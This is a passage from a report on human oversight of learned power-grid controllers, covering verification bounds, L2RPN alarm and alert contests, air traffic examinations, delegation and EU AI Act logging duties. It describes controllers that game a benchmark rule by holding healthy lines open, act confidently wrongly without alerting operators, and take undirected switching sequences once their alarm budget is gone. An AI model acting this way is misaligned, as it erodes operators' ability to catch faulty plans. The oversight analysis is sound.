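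Exact AC flows are much harder, because the equations multiply unknown quantities together, as *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) explains. Early attempts took up to five hours even for small grids, according to *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023). *Closing the Loop* (2022) found that a model of how the grid moves after a disturbance was too complicated for any worst-case guarantee.

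Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, made the proofs easier by adding a training penalty for the worst violation that a fast bounding method could not rule out. Their networks had three hidden layers and predicted the voltage at every bus. The table compares the largest voltage violation in 5,000 test cases with the proven upper bound, in units where 1.00 is the nominal voltage.

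| Grid | Units per layer | Largest violation in tests, new training | Proven bound, ordinary training | Proven bound, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 100 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 100 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 150 | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 250 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The new training greatly reduced the bounds, but a control room could not accept a possible voltage error of 35% of nominal. On the largest grid, the true worst-case error is between 0.05, which a test produced, and 0.35, which the proof allows. The bound of 53 for ordinary training reflects the looseness of the method more than the network's behavior. Giraud and colleagues did prove that their 57-bus network could never overload a line within the range of demand they studied.

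Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, trained neural networks to choose which power lines to switch off when there is a risk of wildfires. They then searched for the demand and fire risks that would make a network's choice cut off the most customers, even after operators had adjusted the power stations as well as possible.

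The largest network tested had 9.64 million adjustable numbers, and the search took about half a minute on a 118-bus grid. It found a case that cut off 42% more demand than the worst of 100 random tests. On a 24-bus grid, a network of the same size could cut off 2.6 times as much demand as random testing had revealed. The search can handle networks this large because it does not have to cover every possibility. The true worst case is therefore at least as bad as the one it finds, which could justify rejecting a network but can never prove one safe.

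Engineers may also want to know which inputs lead a controller to unsafe actions, as well as whether any do. Marzari and colleagues compare methods for mapping these inputs. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map them all, while an approximate one covered 90.8% of them in 12.8 seconds. Operators could use a similar map for a grid controller to see when to distrust its proposals, although the map might omit some dangerous situations.

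Verification methods are still improving, and researchers compare them in a yearly competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

### Why proofs about whole plans are harder

None of these power-system studies proves anything about a series of switching actions. Most of the tools in Marzari and colleagues' survey also deal with one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues warn that a controller can be reliable at every step and still become unsafe as small errors build up.

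To prove something about five successive decisions, a program needs five copies of the neural network, joined by a model of how the grid responds to each action. If the network has 150 units, the five copies have 750, and the number of possible combinations of unit states rises from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2⁷⁵⁰. The flow equations also change with every switching action, so the program has to allow for every sequence the controller might choose. The networks of Giraud and colleagues avoid this difficulty because the grid's connections stay fixed, but their guarantees would no longer hold if a line were opened.

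Bounds also widen with each step. Suppose a program can predict a line's loading to within 0.02 after the first action, and each further action makes the uncertainty 1.5 times larger. After five actions, the uncertainty is about 0.10, so a line predicted at 0.93 could be anywhere from 0.83 to 1.03. The program cannot prove that the line is safe, even if the line would never be overloaded. Splitting the range of starting states narrows the bounds but multiplies the computation. Random outages add more branches, and Marzari and colleagues list rare events over long periods among the unsolved problems.

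Checking one finished plan is much easier than proving that a controller will always produce good ones. Once the actions are fixed, the program can leave the neural network out and examine only the grid. With the DC approximation, it can even cover a whole range of forecasts at each step. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW is due to carry 90 MW, and the output of two wind farms could each differ from the forecast by up to 20 MW. If the line's flow changes by 0.3 MW for each extra megawatt from the first farm and by −0.1 MW for the second, the highest possible flow is

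90 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 98 MW

The line therefore stays within its limit for every combination of wind in that range. Repeating this for each line, step and outage proves that, under the approximation, the plan keeps every line within its limit. The proof no longer applies if the controller changes the plan partway through.

### What people still have to judge

Someone has to decide what a filter or proof should cover. A filter that checks only line loadings will pass a plan that pushes the voltage too high. A proof that covers demand between 60% and 100% of its nominal level, as in Giraud and colleagues' work, does not apply on a cold evening when demand reaches 105%. Operators and planners are well placed to find such gaps because they know which conditions have caused trouble before.

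They also have to keep the grid model accurate. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* notes that a filter's guarantee holds only to the extent that its model, its assumptions about uncertainty and its definition of a safe state are right. The verification program may also contain errors, and the 2026 competition report cites a set of test problems with hidden counterexamples for finding such errors.

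A plan can pass every test and still make no sense, as with the 2026 controller that held healthy lines open to prevent simulated attacks. An operator who sees only that a plan has passed might not look for such a problem. The screen should therefore list what the program tested, such as "line loadings after each single outage, until 16:00", and anything important it did not test, such as voltage.

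## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

A safety filter can reject plainly unsafe plans, but an operator still has to approve everything that passes. A busy control room does not have time to check every plan carefully. A grid company could have the controller flag doubtful proposals so that operators can concentrate on those. The company could also test the controller thoroughly in advance and then let it carry out some actions without an operator's approval.

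In selective checking, the controller flags doubtful plans and the operator checks only those. The share of faulty plans caught is then c × h, where c is the share of faulty plans that the controller flags and h is the share of those that the operator recognises as faulty. Suppose an operator who has to check every plan is so overloaded that half the faulty ones get through. If the controller flags 70% of the faulty plans and the operator, with more time for each, catches 90% of those, the share caught rises from 50% to 63%. But an operator who could catch 80% by checking every plan would catch fewer with selective checking, because nobody checks the 30% of faulty plans that the controller did not flag.

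### Alarms and an attention budget

The organisers of L2RPN tried a form of selective checking in their 2021 contest, which attracted 100 participants. Controllers ran a region of the 118-substation test grid for 24 simulated weeks, and could send an alarm when their confidence in their own actions was low (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to run a power network with trust*).

An alarm consisted of a time and one of three areas of the grid. It included no plan or reason, so the operator knew which area to look at but had no particular action to check. To count as useful, an alarm had to come between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, ideally 35. With less than 10 minutes left, an operator would have no time to study the problem, and the organisers considered a warning more than an hour ahead too vague.

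A controller could meet that rule by sending alarms constantly, so the organisers gave each one an attention budget, α, to represent the operator's limited attention:

α_{t+1} = α_t − κ if the controller sends an alarm

α_{t+1} = min(A, α_t + μ) if it does not

Each alarm uses κ = 1 unit of the controller's budget, which cannot exceed A = 3 units. The budget recovers by 1.5 units a day, so the recovery rate μ is about 0.005 units per five-minute step. A controller can send an alarm only if it has at least 1 unit left. In the invented example below, the controller starts the day with a full budget.

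| Time | Budget before | What happens | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | 3.00 | The controller sends an alarm | 2.00 |
| 08:00 | 2.13 | It sends another | 1.13 |
| 10:00 | 1.25 | It sends a third | 0.25 |
| 16:00 | 0.63 | It needs help but cannot send an alarm | 0.63 |
| 22:00 | 1.00 | It can send alarms again | 1.00 |

If the grid fails at 16:35, the operator gets no useful warning, because the controller used up its alarm budget in the morning. A real control room would not block an urgent alarm, but an operator who had already investigated three false alarms might ignore a fourth.

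A controller scored 100 alarm points for each week it completed and −200 for a blackout without a useful alarm. If it failed after a useful alarm, it scored

100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F

Here m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout, and F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. The published results fit a more lenient formula in which the fraction is squared. An alarm that came 45 minutes ahead and named the wrong area scored 56 in the contest, but would score 40 by the printed formula. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

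| | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a useful alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |

In the other seven blackouts, the controllers sent alarms, but six came only 10 minutes ahead and one 75 minutes ahead. The late ones often followed an attack on a high-voltage line, which the controllers could not have foreseen. The alarms were less accurate about location than timing. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine useful alarms identified the right area, whereas picking an area at random would have been right about three times.

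Most alarms did not precede a blackout. At 0.63 alarms a day, the winner must have sent roughly 80 during the test, in which it failed eight times. Some of the alarms that no blackout followed may have warned of real danger that the controller then dealt with, but an operator would have had to investigate them all.

The blackout with the 75-minute warning is the most worrying for anyone who has to check combined actions. After its last alarm, the second-placed controller had no alarm budget left and began a long sequence of switching actions that took the grid far from its reference topology. Marot and colleagues comment that its actions seemed to lack direction. The winner survived the same period with four actions. An operator would have had most reason to step in during the long sequence, when the second-placed controller could no longer send alarms.

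The organisers also found that alarm rules are harder to write for a better controller. A simple rule sent an alarm whenever a line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave useful warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios for a program that took no action, but in only 10 for one that tried to solve problems. The active program could fix some overloads, so alarms about those wasted its budget. When the organisers added a simulation of possible line outages to the rule, the figures rose to 21 and 13.

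No operator received any of these alarms. The contest compared controllers under an assumed limit on attention, and the organisers chose the size of the attention budget and how fast it recovered. An operator may need longer to recover after dealing with an emergency than after spending ten seconds dismissing a false alarm, but the formula deducts the same amount from the budget for both alarms.

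### Alerts about particular lines

The 2023 contest replaced alarms about areas with alerts about lines. A controller sends an alert if it predicts that losing a particular line could lead to a blackout within the hour. It must send the alert before the simulated opponent attacks the line, so the alert warns of a weakness in the grid rather than reacting to an overload. An operator could respond, for example, by bringing a power station into service before a storm.

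The documentation of Grid2Op gives default rewards for training a controller to send such alerts.

| What happens in the hour after the attack | Alert sent | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| The grid survives | −1 | +1 |
| Blackout | +2 | −10 |

These numbers determine how cautious the controller should be. If the probability of a blackout after the attack is p, sending an alert earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, and staying silent earns −10p + (1 − p) = 1 − 11p. The alert is better when p is above 1/7, or about 14%. At that threshold, six out of seven alerts would be unnecessary. A grid company that wanted fewer interruptions could raise the penalty for a needless alert, but the controller would then miss more dangerous cases.

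Artelys, a French software company, won the contest and published the top three entries' scores in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024).

| Entry | Running the grid | Use of renewables | Alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 | 64.96 |
| Second place | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 | 64.11 |
| Third place | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 | 60.82 |

The contest software, Grid2Op (2023), gives running the grid 60% of the score, using renewables 15% and alerts 25%. The runner-up did better than Artelys at running the grid and using renewables, so Artelys won because of its alerts. The contest therefore rewarded a controller for recognising its limits. But the alert score also depends on the controller's skill, since a controller that rarely fails has less to warn about. Nor does the score show how many dangerous situations each controller missed.

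### Confident and wrong

An alarm depends on the controller's own prediction of whether its plan will work, so the controller sends none when it confidently but wrongly predicts success. In the 2021 contest, the winning controller searched for a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, and sent an alarm only if it found none. If it wrongly predicted that a sequence would work, it would carry out the sequence without alerting the operator.

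The rewards above can't correct this kind of error during operation. Suppose the true probability of a blackout is 40%, but the controller estimates 2%. By that estimate, staying silent earns an average of 0.78 and sending an alert earns −0.94, so the controller stays silent, even though silence actually earns an average of −3.4.

A separate program can monitor the grid for problems that the controller has not detected. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, collected nearly 40,000 simulated blackouts involving two learned controllers and a program that took no action. They trained several programs to predict blackouts. The best one, which combines many small decision trees, correctly predicted whether the grid would survive in 87% of test cases, compared with 50% for guessing. But 25 minutes before a blackout, it wrongly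 predicted survival in 38% of cases.

Half of the test cases came from runs that were about to fail, but such cases would be rare on a real grid. If 10 of every 1,000 stressed states led to a blackout within 25 minutes, and the program wrongly raised an alarm in 10% of the others, it would warn of about six of the ten blackouts and raise 99 false alarms.

The program is also likely to be most useful when operators can already see that something is wrong, because 16 of the 30 inputs it relied on most measured how long a particular line had been overloaded. But about 60% of the learned controllers' blackouts belonged to a group in which, on average, between five and six substations were away from their original configuration. Five minutes before the blackout, the highest line loading in this group averaged only 1.03, lower than in any other group. Lehna and colleagues do not show that the switching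 caused these blackouts, but the figures suggest that unusual topologies, which combined plans tend to produce, can fail with less warning from line loadings.

Operators could guard against silent errors by also checking a random sample of unflagged plans. This would show how often the controller is wrong when it seems confident, but a precise estimate requires many checks. If operators check 60 such plans thoroughly and find no faults, the true share of faulty plans could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence.

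### Examining the controller instead of each decision

A company relies on an examination followed by supervised experience, instead of checking every decision a trained operator makes. The same approach could work for a learned controller. Researchers in British air traffic control have tried the examination part on programs that were not learned controllers, but the method does not depend on how a program makes its decisions.

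*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, published in January 2026, adapts the basic course that NATS, the main British air traffic control company, gives its trainees. The course lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional region of airspace. The researchers rebuilt these exercises in their own simulator for programs to practise on, and hid the examination exercises from the programs, as the college does with its trainees.

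In the examination, each program directed traffic in three half-hour simulations. An instructor watched each run and graded the program on safety, control technique, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A certified assessor then read all the reports and decided whether the program was satisfactory in each area, which it had to be in all of them to pass. The researchers left out radio communication and what the course calls human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake.

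They tested two programs. Hawk follows rules its designers drew up with experts, while Falcon searches for efficient flight paths that meet a set of requirements. After the first round, the designers used the assessors' comments to improve Hawk and entered it again seven months later.

| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
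| Control technique | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither program passed, although both kept aircraft the required distance apart throughout. The assessors marked them down because they did not always *ensure* separation. Suppose one aircraft is climbing towards the level of another whose path it will cross. A program can let it climb and plan to turn it away later, which keeps the two apart if everything goes as expected. Trainees learn instead to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, which is safe even if the next instruction never reaches the pilot.

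A plan that combines several actions might leave a grid without N-1 security for ten minutes between two steps. If nothing breaks in that time, the plan would get full marks in a contest that measures survival. An examiner using the air traffic standard would still fail it, because its safety depended on luck and on the second step going ahead.

The examiners could also partly judge a program's intentions. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), which describes the simulator, explains that numerical scores do not fully capture whether those intentions are appropriate. The simulator's interface therefore lets air traffic controllers see a program's planned manoeuvres, if the program supplies them, and take over individual aircraft. The planned manoeuvres do not show why the program chose them over others.

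To check whether human graders were consistent enough for this purpose, the researchers had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 runs, some by programs and some by trainees. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means they put the runs in the same order and 0 means no relation. They agreed as much when grading programs as when grading trainees. This agreement is reasonable, but individual grades still varied, so there is good reason to have another person review all the reports.

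A short examination can reveal bad habits but provides little evidence about rare failures. Ninety minutes without an accident are compatible with a true rate of up to two accidents an hour, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without an accident. Computers can simulate that much operation, but the result then depends on the simulator. In a side test of the 2023 grid contest, Artelys moved its controller to a more realistic simulator, and the controller's score fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then rose to 63.29 after further training. A company would also need to repeat the examination with fresh exercises after retraining, since the new version may behave differently.

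AI4REALNET has a broader test for power grids, railways and air traffic. Its protocol has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a project summary in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. Some indicators cover reliability and efficiency, and others measure workload, trust and how well people and the controller work together. The tests simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures to check whether the controller can recover. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out two rounds of tests.

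The protocol can reveal weaknesses that the air traffic examination misses, such as a controller that performs well but overloads its operator. The air traffic examination has a clearer decision rule, under which good planning cannot make up for unsatisfactory safety. A grid company that used the 62 indicators to grant permission would need a similar rule. If it averaged them, high scores for speed and usability could hide a failure to maintain N-1 security.

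### Two precedents for automatic action

Google handed control of the cooling in its data centres to a program in stages. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings, which staff reviewed and applied by hand. In 2018, they announced that a new version was applying the settings itself under staff supervision. They said that carrying out the recommendations had taken operators too much effort.

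Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system chose the best combination that met its safety constraints. It discarded low-confidence actions. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen settings again before applying them. Google also kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. Operators could switch the system off at any time, and conventional control rules would take over.

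Switching from a learned controller back to manual control is harder on a power grid than in a data centre. A data centre can return to conventional cooling rules that are known to work, but a grid operator who switches off the controller halfway through a plan may be left with a topology for which nobody has planned the next step. Before delegating a plan, a grid company would therefore need to know that an operator could safely take over after each action.

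Nordic grid companies already use system protection schemes, which act without a person's approval. If an important line trips, such a scheme can immediately disconnect a power station or a large industrial customer, or change the flow on a direct-current link. Suppose two lines, each with a limit of 600 MW, carry a total of 900 MW from a group of hydroelectric stations. If one line trips, the other would carry 150% of its limit. A scheme that instantly disconnects 350 MW of generation reduces the load to 550 MW, or 92% of the limit. Without the scheme, the two lines together could safely carry only 600 MW.

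Nobody approves a disconnection when a protection scheme triggers it, but engineers have studied the scheme's rule beforehand. They know which event triggers it, what it will do and why, and they can work out what would happen if it failed to act or acted by mistake. They have no such knowledge of a new combination of actions that a learned controller chooses during an emergency, so the success of protection schemes is not evidence that such a controller would be safe. It does show that grid companies accept automatic action when people have checked it in advance.

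### How far to delegate

Suppose a learned controller proposes splitting a substation at 14:00 and opening a line at 14:10. A simulation shows that every line would stay below 96% of its limit after any single outage, at each step and until the evening. Nobody can explain why the controller chose this plan. Whether the plan should need a person's approval depends partly on legal duties of oversight, but there are also practical arguments for and against requiring it.

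One position is that controllers should only assist operators. Marot and colleagues expected that grid companies would not use fully autonomous controllers soon, because the required reliability is so high. Marot (2022) adds that operators would not trust them, and proposes an assistant that leaves people in control. The contest results supported this view, since the best controllers of 2021 failed in a third of the test weeks. The 2026 controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues completed 91% of test weeks, which weakens the argument but does not refute it. The contests are harsher than normal operation, but a real blackout does far more harm than losing points in a contest.

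Responsibility is another argument for keeping the decision with people. In the presentation *AINETUS*, AI4REALNET's coordinator, Bessa, notes that people remain accountable for critical infrastructure even as they come to depend on AI for support. Operators who will have to answer for a plan can reasonably insist on the power to refuse it.

It is unclear, however, what approval would add for the two o'clock plan. A program could confirm that the simulation passed, and because of automation bias, a busy operator will probably do little more than that. Approval is more valuable when the operator looks for what the simulation leaves out, such as technicians working at the substation or a voltage problem nearby. If the company instead requires a full explanation of every choice, operators will have to reject this plan despite its good predicted results, and perhaps pay for redispatch.

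Others favour gradual delegation, in which the controller first makes recommendations, then carries out a few kinds of routine action, and gets more freedom as its record improves. AI4REALNET's work covers a similar range, from full human control through joint learning to full control by AI. Gradual delegation saves operators' attention for difficult plans, and each stage provides evidence for deciding on the next. Google's experience shows that it can work in an industrial setting.

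A controller's success on easy tasks is weak evidence that it can handle hard ones. Three hundred successful single actions on calm days would not show that it can combine five during a storm. A company would need to set limits on automatic action for each kind of plan and relax them only on evidence from similar plans. It could, for instance, allow automatic action only when a plan has at most two linked actions, meets N-1 security at every step, and lets the operator stop safely between actions.

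The two o'clock plan might meet those conditions, but so might the plan to hold healthy lines open in the 2026 contest, which helped only because of a benchmark rule. If the company also required a clear improvement over doing nothing in the simulation, the contest plan would go to an operator, and so would some sensible preparations for a later outage. If the two o'clock plan relieves an overload that is visible in the forecast, the company has a reason to carry it out without knowing how the controller found it, though it still wouldn't know whether a simpler plan existed.

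The strongest argument for automatic action is speed. In the Iberian blackout, operators had no time to connect the remaining shunt reactors. Requiring approval in such a case means that no action is taken. Bessa also points out that established control-room tools can be too slow to choose topology actions in real time.

But people who are too slow to approve an action are also too slow to stop a bad one. In emergencies, the grid is least like the controller's training data, and measurements and models are least reliable. The two o'clock plan leaves time for checking, because its steps are ten minutes apart and a computer can check them in seconds. An emergency that lasts a few seconds may not leave enough time even to simulate the result.

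A learned controller could still help by working in advance, searching overnight for responses to thousands of possible failures. Engineers could simulate the most useful responses under a range of conditions. They would then program a fixed rule for each response they approved, stating the event that triggers it and the conditions under which it applies. Engineers might never learn why the controller had suggested a response, but like the designers of a protection scheme, they would know what each rule does and when it will act.

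## Records and legal duties of oversight

If a plan goes wrong, someone may later have to find out why, whether an operator approved it or a program carried it out automatically. That requires records of the controller's inputs, outputs and actions, and of what the operator knew, decided and did. From December 2027, EU law will require some of these records for high-risk AI systems, along with effective human oversight. In North America, binding rules hold grid companies responsible for reliability whatever software they use, and guidance on AI is voluntary.

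### Reconstructing an overload

In this invented event, a town gets its power from a local power station and three lines, A, B and C. Line A comes from a neighbouring substation whose own supply line is approaching an overload. At 13:50, a learned controller proposes raising the local station's output from 60 to 100 MW at 14:00 and opening line A at 14:10, so that the town no longer draws power through that supply line. The operator thinks the 40 MW increase is too expensive, reduces it to 10 MW and approves the plan. At 14:20, lightning disables line B. Line C, which has a limit of 250 MW, now carries 270 MW.

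The control room's ordinary measurements would show the station at 70 MW, line A open and line C overloaded. They would not show whether the controller had proposed too little output, the operator had reduced the proposed amount or the station had failed to deliver it. An investigator needs other records to determine which of these happened.

| Record | In this example | Question left open without it |
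|---|---|---|
| Input data | Measurements at 13:50 and a forecast that the town would need 300 MW at 14:20 | Did the controller rely on a wrong forecast? |
| Model version | The version installed after retraining the week before | Had the company tested this version? |
| Alternatives offered | A second plan that kept line A closed but cost more | Did the operator have a safer choice? |
| Simulation results | Line C at 80% of its limit after the loss of line B | Did anyone check what would happen if line B failed? |
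| Operator's changes and approval | 40 MW changed to 10 MW at 13:56, plan approved at 13:57 | Who reduced the redispatch, and when? |
| Actions executed | Station at 70 MW by 14:03, line A open at 14:10 | Did the equipment do what the operator had approved? |

The town needed 340 MW at 14:20, not 300. An investigator can use the saved data to calculate, for both figures, how heavily line C would have been loaded after the loss of line B.

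| | Demand as forecast (300 MW) | Actual demand (340 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Station at 100 MW, as the controller proposed | 80% | 96% |
| Station at 70 MW, as the operator approved | 92% | 108% |

The overload would not have happened without both the forecast error and the operator's change. If the company had saved the forecast but not the change, the investigator might blame the forecast alone. The operator would probably get all the blame if the company had saved only the change.

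The 80% result in the simulation record is for the plan as proposed. Unless the records also contain a 92% result, the operator approved a changed plan that nobody had simulated. Simulating the changed plan would not have prevented the overload, because it would also have passed, but simulating it with a range of forecasts might have.

Records of a combined action also need a common reference number. The order to the power station and the opening of line A are separate events and may be recorded in separate computer systems. If nothing links them to the same plan, an investigator could judge the opening of line A by itself and miss that it depended on the extra generation.

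To rerun the controller's decision, the company must also keep the software settings and the version of the grid model. Some controllers, such as the neural network that Dmitruka and Freivalds trained, draw their actions at random. For those, the company also needs the random seed, the starting number that determines the draws.

Storage is a minor obstacle. Ten thousand measurements at eight bytes each take 80 kilobytes, so a snapshot every five minutes adds up to about 8.4 gigabytes a year. Collecting matching records from the controller, the simulation program and the switching system is likely to be harder.

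Even complete records may not explain the controller's choice, because the controller may not have produced a reason to record. An investigator could rerun the decision with a forecast of 340 MW and find that the controller proposes 80 MW of extra generation instead of 40. That would show that the forecast affected the size of the redispatch, but not why the controller selected opening line A over the other plan.

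### What utilities could reconstruct in 2026

In October 2026, an expert told the trade publication Utility Dive that most utilities would be unable to establish afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, reports that outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI in the industry. The uses Wilden mentions, such as forecasting demand and prioritising equipment maintenance, are easier to reconstruct than a series of switching actions. If utilities struggle to reconstruct these simpler uses, they are unlikely to be ready for combined plans.

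Missing information is a problem in investigations of human decisions too, as EPRI's review of the Iberian blackout showed.

New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI with an order on 17 September. The order contains no findings about how well utilities keep records, although the headline of Walton (2026), *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, calls the inquiry an audit. Electric, gas and water utilities have 60 days, until mid-November, to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies and procedures for it. The commission will then compare those policies with accepted frameworks for governing AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

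New York's order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which would include a learned controller. The commission's concerns include configuration errors, cyberattacks, lack of transparency and systems that fail when conditions change. Utilities will have to report their AI use twice a year and state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026).

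These inventories could show the commission that a utility has a learned controller and whether its policy is to keep records, but no one could use them to reconstruct the overload above. For that, the commission would have to ask a utility to pick a past decision and reproduce it from its files.

### When a grid program is high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes its main logging and oversight duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, including AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on guidelines the European Commission drafted in May 2026, adds the condition that the organisation using the system must be one its government has designated as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. A national grid company probably meets that condition,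 so the main uncertainty for a learned controller is whether it counts as a safety component.

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says that a system qualifies as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. McCann FitzGerald stress that the term has a narrow meaning in the draft. A system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, so one that only improves efficiency or cost does not qualify. EU lawmakers amended the definition in 2026. They explain in the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, that the old definition was not clear enough and that the term should cover only systems that could harm people or property.

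The Commission's AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page based on the draft guidelines, gives examples from electricity grids.

| Program | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports decisions about critical functions |
| Warns the control room of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and a false warning causes no outage |
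| Forecasts demand to optimise the grid | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Forecasts imbalances under a person's supervision | No | It has no direct link to harm, although errors could affect grid stability |

The first two examples are hard to tell apart, since an operator could use either program to decide whether to switch something. The draft also treats extra precautions inconsistently. It classifies a program that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk even though the bridges can operate without it, but exempts the outage warning partly because the grid can operate safely without it.

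None of the examples is a program that proposes switching plans, but one built to prevent overloads seems more likely to be high-risk than not. Like the anomaly detector, it supports decisions about load distribution and grid stability. A grid company could argue that its controller, like the outage warning, only gives operators more options. But a false warning does no damage by itself, while a faulty plan can overload a line if the operator approves it.

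Having an operator approve every plan would not change this. According to Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, the draft makes clear that human involvement does not rule out a high-risk classification, which depends on the system's intended purpose. Identical controllers could therefore be classified differently if a company described one as a tool for preventing overloads and the other as a tool for reducing redispatch costs. The second would look like an optimisation program unless a regulator classified it by what would happen if it failed.

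The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

### Logging and oversight under Articles 12 and 14

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations where the system may pose a risk and monitor how it works in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people from a distance by features such as their faces. For a grid controller, the company has to work out which events to record.

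A log limited to the controller's inputs and outputs might satisfy Article 12 but not be enough to explain the invented overload. The operator's change from 40 to 10 MW could be recorded in the control room's software, and the power station's response in another system. Other articles require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short if people only notice a puzzling event when it happens again a year later.

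Article 14 requires the provider, the organisation that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

- understand the system's relevant capabilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
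- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A grid company that builds its own controller has the builder's duties as well as the deployer's.

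The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk systems, but this right does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure. A household that loses power after a faulty switching plan therefore cannot use this right to learn what part the controller played.

### Dates after the 2026 amendments

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI systems built into products with their own EU safety rules.

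One reason for the delay is that technical standards were not ready. A company that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. An updated version of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A grid company designing its logs today therefore has no finished official standard to follow. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments mostly bought time and left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

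McCann FitzGerald explain that a system already in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A learned controller needs retraining as the grid changes, and retraining can alter its proposals without changing its code. If retraining counts as a significant change in design, it could end the exemption. State-owned grid companies such as TenneT will also need to know whether they count as public authorities.

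### Overseeing a plan that nobody can fully follow

Article 14 requires operators to understand the system's relevant capabilities and limits, which is different from understanding each plan. It does not state that they must be able to retrace every calculation. On a lenient reading, operators comply if they know where the controller tends to fail, can see a simulation of each step and are free to refuse. Air passengers accept similar supervision from pilots, who oversee an autopilot without working through its equations.

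Under a stricter reading, based on the word "effectively", oversight is not effective if operators approve faulty plans as readily as sound ones, however much information is on the screen. The law sets no minimum share of faulty plans that operators must catch. No known experiment has measured that share for grid operators, so a company could not show that its operators would meet a minimum if there were one.

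The lenient reading fits the wording better, because Article 14 qualifies its list with "as appropriate and proportionate" and calls for people to use whatever interpretation tools are available. But a company that relied on this reading would need good evidence that its simulations and training make up for what operators cannot see. Results from testing operators with deliberately faulty plans would be much stronger evidence than thousands of recorded approvals, because operators who had stopped checking could produce the same record.

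The duty concerning automation bias is easy to meet formally, because training can make operators aware of the bias. The air traffic experiments suggest that this awareness may not help much when operators are busy.

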